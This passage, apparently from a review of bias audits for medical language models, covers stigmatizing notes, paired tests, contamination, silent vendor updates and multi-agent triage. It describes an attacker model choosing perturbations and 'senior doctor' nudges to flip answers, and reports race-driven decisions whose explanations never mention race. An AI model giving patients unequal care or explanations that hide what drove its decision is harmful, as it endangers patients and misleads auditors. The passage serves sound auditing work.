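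In a further test with simulated conversations, diagnostic accuracy fell by 5% to 9% for every type of change, from using capital letters to swapping the patient's gender. It's odd that such different changes lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, and something common to all the altered copies may have contributed.

Clinicians write most of what a model reads in a hospital, and some of their notes express suspicion of patients. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how such notes affect nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then reworded up to 21 passages in each to express doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note is "insisting" on it in the reworded one. The vital signs and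 lab results stayed the same. Each version came with 128 combinations of name, age, sex and other details, and the models chose among four levels of care.

All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. One stigmatizing sentence was enough to shift their decisions, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt caused the largest shifts. The wording affected decisions far more than the patient's stated race, sex or age did.

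A paired test that changes only the patient's race would miss bias that comes from the clinician's wording, because it keeps that wording fixed. If clinicians express doubt about Black patients more often in their notes, a model that ignores race can still recommend less care for Black patients. An auditor can test for this by rewording real notes neutrally and checking whether the model's advice changes more for one group than for another.

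The study's weaknesses include using only one invented patient story per disease and scoring more care as better, so the largest opioid dose on offer gets the top score in the sickle cell case. Some of the rewording also changes the facts slightly. "Narcotic dependent" suggests a diagnosis that isn't in the neutral note, which says only that the patient usually needs opioids during a pain crisis. But Jarrett and colleagues, who checked against what happened to patients, also found that stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording.

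The problem is hard to fix with instructions. For each disease, Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had done worst. Longer reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. Asking the model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, which suggests that models are poor at spotting the wording that influences them.

### The same models, with gaps of 1 point and 20

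The choice of cases can change a result more than the choice of model. In *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the first release of FairMedQA on the same versions of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o that Benkirane and colleagues had tested with their Counterfactual Patient Variations. The table shows the accuracy gaps that Xiao and colleagues report, in percentage points.

| Groups | Model | Counterfactual Patient Variations | FairMedQA, first release |
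|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.5 | 16.9 |
| Men and women | GPT-4o | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| White and Black patients | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| White and Black patients | GPT-4o | 4.2 | 18.7 |

The direction of the accuracy gap between men and women differs between the datasets. Both models in the Counterfactual Patient Variations were slightly more accurate for women, while all five models in FairMedQA's main results were more accurate for men.

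Since the models were the same, the difference must come from the tests. The source of the questions is probably not the main reason, because *DiversityMedQA* also used exam questions and found almost no gap between men and women for GPT-4o.

The background text is a more likely reason. In the bladder cancer item, the model has to identify the drug the patient received before it can explain how the drug works. The Black patient's version adds that insurance limits made him ineligible for certain standard treatments. Cisplatin is a standard treatment, so there is some reason to suspect another drug, although the hearing loss still points to cisplatin. The two versions also differ in much more than race, so a wrong answer doesn't prove racial bias.

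Selection also matters, because the writing model's repeated attempts to make GPT-4o mini fail would have produced more failures even without bias. A model that errs at random on 10% of versions will err at least once in three attempts 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). GPT-4o mini's own accuracy gaps on the finished items were 32 to 43 points, compared with 11 to 15 for GPT-4.1, so the items are clearly fitted to the model that helped select them. But versions for all six groups went through this process, so extra attempts alone shouldn't have favored one group. The contrast between comfortable and difficult lives probably explains much of the difference between groups.

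The gaps are still more than noise. GPT-4.1 answered 16.2% of the questions correctly only when the patient was white. Its overall gap was 14.9 points, so it must have answered about 1.3% correctly only when the patient was Black. Random variation would have made these two percentages much closer.

FairMedQA therefore shows that descriptions exist which make these models fail a poor Black patient and not a rich white one. It can't show how common such failures are. A hospital shouldn't conclude from GPT-4.1's gap that the model would get one in seven of its Black patients wrong, because its patients don't arrive with descriptions written to cause mistakes. (GPT-4.1 also wrote the versions used in the main results, and then came out as the fairest of the five models. An auditor who wants to rank models should check the ranking on items by a different writer.)

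The small gaps in the Counterfactual Patient Variations don't show that the models are unbiased either. Real records mention insurance problems, missed appointments and confusion about treatment, which a test that swaps one word leaves out. Test cases that include such background details from a hospital's own records, as often as they occur there, would give a better estimate.

### When the right answer depends on the patient

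A paired test counts any change in the answer as a failure, so it works only on cases where the correct answer is the same for both patients. Xiao and colleagues therefore dropped exam questions where race or sex might affect the diagnosis. Gourabathina and colleagues removed 39 of their 100 cancer cases to exclude cancers specific to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

This makes the scoring fair but leaves a lot of medicine untested. Benkirane and colleagues left out pregnancy and women's health, where a model's mistakes would affect almost only women. Sickle cell disease is hard to include in a racial comparison because most people with the disease in the United States are Black. Huang and colleagues therefore made all their sickle cell patients Black, so that part of their study couldn't compare races.

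A model can also pass a test that requires equal answers by ignoring medically relevant differences between patients. A model that never suggested a pregnancy test before an abdominal scan would give men and women identical advice and endanger some of the women. For such cases, clinicians need to specify the correct answer for each version of the patient, and the auditor should compare accuracy across versions instead of counting how often the answer changes.

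Many cases fall between these extremes. When a disease occurs in both sexes but is much more common in one, people disagree about how much the patient's sex should influence the decision.

### A two-week headache

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) is a good example. The test case describes a patient who has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Wong gave three models the same description but varied the patient's age and sex, running each combination 30 times for a total of 630 trials. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to the emergency room.

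| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |

Noise can't explain gaps like Claude's at age 25. Wong attributes them to the diagnosis of idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure in the skull with no known cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed it in every woman of 25 or 38, in 77% of men of 25 and in 27% of men of 38. It never diagnosed IIH at 65, where the gap in emergency referrals also disappears. In Wong's account, the models diagnose IIH in young women and treat it as suitable for an office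 visit, while for men they give more weight to a tumor or other mass.

This explanation fits Gemini better than the other two. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of the 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to the emergency room. GPT-5.4 mini diagnosed IIH in only 20 of the 30 women aged 25 but sent just two of the 30 to the emergency room, so at least eight women without that diagnosis weren't sent either. Wong's format listed the diagnosis before the urgency, so asking for the urgency first would be an easy way to test how much the diagnosis matters.

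All 630 trials used the same set of symptoms, so they don't show how often such gaps occur. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) swapped the patient's sex in real emergency records from two countries, and the model's score was only about 1.1% more likely to be less severe for the female version. Both results could be true, because if one record in 100 produced a 90-point gap like Claude's and the rest produced none, the average gap would be 0.9 points. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss the gap for young women with headaches.

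The argument that the models reasoned soundly starts from how common the diseases are. Suppose that among young adults with these symptoms, ten men and ten women have a mass, while ten men and 70 women have IIH. For either sex, if *m* patients have a mass and *h* have IIH, the chance that a patient has a mass is

$$\Pr[\text{mass} \mid \text{symptoms}] = \frac{m}{m+h}$$

This gives 50% for men and 12.5% for women. A doctor who ignored the difference would be discarding real information. The models' answers may also have differed less than they appear to in the table, because many of the "doctor appointment" answers for women called for urgent or prompt evaluation. The men's rates may be the wrong ones, since needless emergency visits have drawbacks too, but no clinician judged which rate was right.

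But correct probabilities can still lead to unequal care. In the made-up example, a model with accurate probabilities would send every man and no woman to the emergency room if it sent only patients whose chance of a mass was above 20%. It would catch all ten men with a mass and miss all ten women with one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the 20% threshold. If a one-in-eight chance is enough to justify an urgent scan, the model should send everyone.

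Wong argues that the difference is bias mainly because IIH is also urgent. Without prompt treatment, it can permanently damage the optic nerve and a patient's sight. Doctors also can't confirm that the pressure has no known cause until they have looked for one, so a young woman needs the examination before anyone can rely on the reassuring diagnosis. The models' average severity ratings for the symptoms were 7 to 9 out of 10, whoever the patient was.

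The history of women's care supports this reading. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized for a heart attack died in the hospital more than twice as often as men of the same age. They also cite a registry of 598,911 heart attack admissions in which women received less aggressive tests and treatment than men of the same race. A model trained on text that reflects this care may have learned both which diseases women get and how doctors have treated women.

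The case for bias looks stronger for these symptoms, because both of the likely diagnoses call for a prompt examination. Follow-up data on young men and women with these symptoms could settle the question if it included their final diagnoses, including tumors and blood clots in the brain's veins, and how long they waited to be examined. The models' advice to young women would be defensible if women who got an office appointment within a day or two lost no more sight and had no more missed tumors than women sent straight to the emergency room, but it would be a dangerous error if the delay caused some of them to lose vision.

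A hospital can't run that study for every symptom before it buys a model, but it can ask several emergency doctors to write down the right level of care for each version of a case before anyone sees the model's answers. If the doctors agree that the patient's sex shouldn't matter, a difference between the model's answers counts against it. No paired test can show whether sex should matter in the cases where the doctors disagree.

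## Does a benchmark result hold for the product in use?

A published bias result describes one model, tested on one set of questions at one time. By the time a hospital reads it, the training data for newer models may include the questions, and the vendor may have changed the model or the software around it. Even a hospital that trusts the test cases and the statistics has to check whether the result still applies to the product it uses.

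### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data. It is hard to prevent with public medical questions, because websites copy them and developers train on much of the web. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) cites a search of Dolma, an open collection of training text, that found matches for 99.21% of the test questions in MedQA, the American exam set from which FairMedQA takes its items. The search looked for runs of eight matching words, which is a loose criterion. Unless the researchers excluded stock phrases, a question could match on "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" alone. But nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can run even this rough search on its training data.

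Outsiders can look for signs of memorization in the model's answers. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing question. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a matching question 26.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, while the lowest rate was 9.3%. On average, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest.

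This is only indirect evidence of contamination, because a good model can sometimes infer the question from four unusual drug names, and questions that are easy to guess may also be easy to answer. Memorization also can't explain most of the scores, since for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

A paired test seems safe from contamination, because the model has usually seen both versions of a case equally often. If memorization adds five points to the score for Black and white patients alike, the gap between them stays the same. But memorization can also hide bias. A model that recognizes a question may recall the answer without weighing the patient's details, so changing the patient's race has no effect. If the model has memorized a share *m* of the cases in this way, and the true net difference between groups on unfamiliar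 cases is *δ*, the auditor will measure

$$\delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)\,\delta$$

When the model has memorized a quarter of the cases, a true difference of 4 points appears as 3 points on the benchmark. The hospital's own patients are new to the model, so the full 4-point difference would apply to them.

If a model has memorized a published question about a man and the auditor changes the man to a woman, the model might do better on the original only because it matches the memorized text. The auditor could then mistake this difference for a bias against women. An auditor can avoid this problem by starting from questions that don't mention the attribute being tested, as Benkirane and colleagues did for ethnicity.

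### Scores near the ceiling

Keeping questions private reduces contamination but doesn't make the questions harder. Cirkel and colleagues obtained 7,485 restricted-access items from the institute that writes Germany's medical licensing exams. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 99.31% of the first exam correctly. If a model averages 99% over two groups of equal size, the accuracy gap between them can't be more than 2 points. A small gap may then mean only that the questions were too easy for the patient's identity to affect the answers.

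Harder questions leave more room for scores to differ. When Cirkel and colleagues kept only the 93 text questions from the first exam that at least two leading models had missed, four top models scored from 75% to 89%. An auditor could write paired tests from questions like these, but they would probably also raise the noise floor.

Removing the answer options has a larger effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when models had to write their own answers. Part of the drop is artificial, since questions like "which of the following is true?" make little sense without the options. But a doctor who asks a model about a patient doesn't supply four possible diagnoses. A model that shows no bias on a multiple-choice exam could still show some when it has to produce the diagnosis itself.

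### A bias test that its owner retired

High scores made Vals AI's *MedQA* less useful as a bias test. The company took 2,000 MedQA questions and had GPT-4o write common stereotypes about Black, Hispanic, white, Asian and Indigenous patients. It then added the stereotypes to the questions without changing the correct answers. In one example, the patient is a Black woman whom staff perceive as hostile and assume to be distrustful.

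In the final ranking, from April 2026, OpenAI's o1 led with 96.52%, and the next two models were within 0.15 points of it. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, explaining that almost all recent ones score above 95%. (Its own table has GPT-5.2 at 94% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92%.)

High accuracy did not rule out bias. The top scorer, o1, was one of two models that did significantly worse with the stereotypes about every race. With 2,000 questions and a score near 96.5%, a drop of about one percentage point is statistically significant. But o1 also did worse with the stereotypes about white patients, so perhaps any irrelevant remark about a patient distracts it. Comparing the Black and white versions directly would have helped separate distraction from racial bias.

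The three models that Vals AI flagged for at least some races all date from 2024. Vals AI never published its altered questions, which made contamination less likely but also prevents anyone else, such as a hospital, from running the test on newer models.

### Tests that adapt to the model

A fixed test covers only the weaknesses its writers thought of. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for new weaknesses. The final version appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026 as *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*.

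The fairness test starts from 415 multiple-choice cases. Each of 15 models first answered each original case five times, and its most common answer became the reference. An attacking model then used the case and the reference answer to select the change it predicted was most likely to produce a different answer. It could change the patient's identity, writing style or emotional tone, or add a sentence favoring another answer, such as a senior doctor's opinion. The patient's illness stayed the same, and the test counted any change of answer as bias.

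The added sentences changed 81.1% of answers. Changes in emotional tone, identity and writing style each altered about 24%. On average, at least one of the four kinds of change altered the answer in 87% of cases.

That 87% is a poor measure of unfairness, because most of it comes from the added sentences. A model that gives in to a senior doctor's opinion may be too easily led, but it isn't treating one group of patients worse than another. The 24.0% for identity is more relevant, but it is a worst-case figure. For each case, the attacker picked whichever of 16 labels seemed most likely to change the answer, so a hospital shouldn't expect a quarter of its patients to get different advice because of who they are. Pan and colleagues also don't break the changes down by direction, so some may have favored the disadvantaged group, and they don't compare them with the changes that harmless rewording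 would cause.

An adaptive test plausibly finds more than a fixed one, but the fairness results don't show how much more, because the researchers didn't compare the attacker's choices with labels picked at random. They argue that nudges worked poorly on MedQA questions and well on the new cases, perhaps because models had learned to ignore such tricks in familiar exam material. But elsewhere in the paper they describe nudges as highly effective on MedQA too.

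Adaptive tests also make it harder to compare models. If the attacker tries "unhoused" on one model and "very low income" on another, the results come from different tests. An auditor could solve this by collecting the changes that worked on any model and trying them all on every model, but that collection would be a fixed test and would start to go out of date.

### The same name, a different model

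Vendors often sell a model under a general name and later change which model the name refers to. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on one, and only two published a list showing the current version behind each general name.

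None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their queries was the one in the published safety tests. Six also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use, which could discourage independent testing. One person assigned the scores, though a coauthor checked the evidence behind them.

Unannounced changes seem to be fairly common. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year.

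Nearly all the changes affected models with public weights that other companies hosted. The researchers found no changes in the 19 models they monitored on OpenAI's own service, but found two in the four models they monitored on Microsoft's Azure, including one in GPT-4o. A hospital that buys a model through a cloud company therefore can't assume that it behaves exactly as it does on the developer's service. No vendor confirmed a particular change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Many of the changes may have had no effect on patients.

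Openly announced updates can also make some answers worse. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* reports that for 81 of 376 workshop prompts, GPT-3.5 answered appropriately but at least one newer version did not. Some of these reversals were probably noise, because a failure by any one of the newer versions counted. The models are long out of date, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an update will keep all of the old version's appropriate answers.

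### Instructions, settings and lookups

A hospital's product usually adds its own instructions, which can greatly change a model's results. When Pan and colleagues told models that more than one option could be correct, the median MedQA score fell only from 86% to 80%, but three models, including the medical model MedGemma, lost more than 35%. In EQUITRIAGE, which bears more directly on bias, telling models to ignore demographics made two of them much less consistent. Settings can also affect results. In the pain audit, DeepSeek offered opioids to Black patients more often than to white men when its reasoning was switched on.

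Looking up documents before answering can change a model's answers. In the ChatGPT workshop, GPT-4 gave inappropriate answers to 17.8% of prompts with internet access and 16.5% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but a hospital's private collection of guidelines could have a larger effect. An auditor can find out only by testing the product with document lookup switched on.

### When a team of models decides

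Some medical products have several models discuss a case before giving one answer. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether discussion removes racial bias. The study took 120 real emergency cases from the Boston database that EQUITRIAGE also used, and changed only the patient's stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies assigned an urgency level independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own in two rounds. A final step combined the five answers into one decision.

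The researchers tried five models and four arrangements, which determined whose answers each copy could read. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams gave the Black versions more urgent levels on average than the white versions, and in the other three there was no difference. The direction is very consistent, although the runs are not independent because they all used the same 120 cases. The direction also agrees with the *Nature Medicine* audit, in which models recommended urgent care more often for Black patients.

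The differences were small. For two of the models, the table shows the net number of urgency levels by which the Black versions ranked higher per 100 cases.

| Whose answers each copy could read | Qwen3, before discussion | Qwen3, final decision | Mistral, before discussion | Mistral, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the others' | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Two neighbors' | 3.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
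| Only the previous copy's | 3.3 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| Exchanges through a central copy | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The answers given before discussion are a reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' conclusion that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies its bias. The arrangement can't affect these answers, because the copies haven't yet read anything from one another. Mistral's figure still ranges from 2.2 to 8.6, and variation of that size could account for most of the apparent amplification. The study shows fairly convincingly that discussion didn't remove the difference, but not which arrangement makes it worse.

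Several common checks would have missed the problem. The models were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, and each patient's record looked reasonable by itself. The researchers had two of the models explain their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind the differing decisions mentioned race. But a paired test of a single model would have caught the problem, because all five models tended to give the Black version a more urgent level before any discussion. Llama gave the two versions different levels in only 110 of 1,440 comparisons, but the Black version got the more urgent level in 99 of them. The warning that a team can be biased even if its members pass a paired test rests on a weaker finding about sex. In one arrangement, the copies shifted toward ordering more scans for men during the discussion, but the shift had disappeared by the final decision.

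At the last step, instructing the model that combined the answers to be fair, or hiding the patient's race from it, changed the difference by no more than about 2 levels per 100 cases, because the copies' earlier answers already reflected race. Asking every copy to correct its own bias made the difference larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case before any copy read it necessarily eliminated the difference, with little change in accuracy, but real records would still contain indirect cues to race.

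### What it costs to keep a result current

The simplest partial fix is for hospitals and researchers to buy a dated version of the model and cite it in every result. The hospital then misses the vendor's improvements, including fixes for known problems, and has to test again when the vendor retires the version. The version date also may not cover the instructions, filters and lookup software around the model, so the contract should require the vendor to announce changes to those too.

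Private test items make it less likely that a model has memorized the answers. But outsiders can't check the items for mistakes, and the owner has to keep paying for the test, which Vals AI stopped doing. The items also don't stay entirely private, because the auditor must send them to the vendor's service. The auditor should make sure the vendor can't train on them.

Publishers of public tests can make contamination easier to detect. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method called DyePack, in which the publisher mixes marked items into the test before releasing it. A model that responds to the marks has probably trained on the test. The publisher has to keep the marks secret, and finding contamination doesn't restore the test's value.

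Fresh variants are easy to generate, but clinicians need to review them. Two physicians checked samples of exam questions rewritten by Pan and colleagues' software. They judged 96% to 97% valid for two kinds of rewriting and 86% valid for a third, which added answer options. If one variant in seven is faulty, those errors could account for a difference of a few points between groups. Fresh variants also make this year's result harder to compare with last year's, unless the auditor keeps some of the old items.

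*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language models in use, therefore recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh one. It measures how much an update changes the system's behavior by

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

where *x* is a case and *g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses, such as answering or passing the case to a person. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so it only marks a case for someone to inspect.

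For a bias audit, the outcome could be the urgency level. Some answers would change even without an update, so the auditor has to compare *D* with the noise floor. But *D* isn't enough to tell whether bias has changed, because an update that changes 5% of answers could leave the difference between men and women unchanged or double it. The auditor also needs to rerun the paired tests and compare the net difference before and after the update.

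The queries cost little. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $8.89 to run 3,076 exam questions on GPT-5.6 Luna. At that rate, the 1,960 paired tests needed to detect a 2-point difference in the earlier example would cost about $11. Detecting that an update has made the difference 2 points worse could take up to twice as many pairs for each version, which is still cheap. Staff time costs more, because someone has to maintain the test and clinicians have to read the cases where the answers changed.

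The hospital also has to know when to rerun the test. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking one model every hour with their one-letter prompt costs 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for asking it 100 exam questions every hour. Their method needs token probabilities, but only 23% of the hosted models they could reach on one large marketplace provided them. If a model doesn't provide them, a hospital can send it a few dozen of the hospital's own borderline cases every week and run the full audit if the answers shift by more than the noise floor.

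Ideally, the hospital would test an update before using it with patients. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that blocks a new version until it meets the customer's standards for safety and performance, which could include a limit on how much results differ between patient groups. This works only if the old version stays available during the test. If the vendor replaces it before the test is finished, the hospital can only switch the product off or let staff use a version that nobody has audited for bias.
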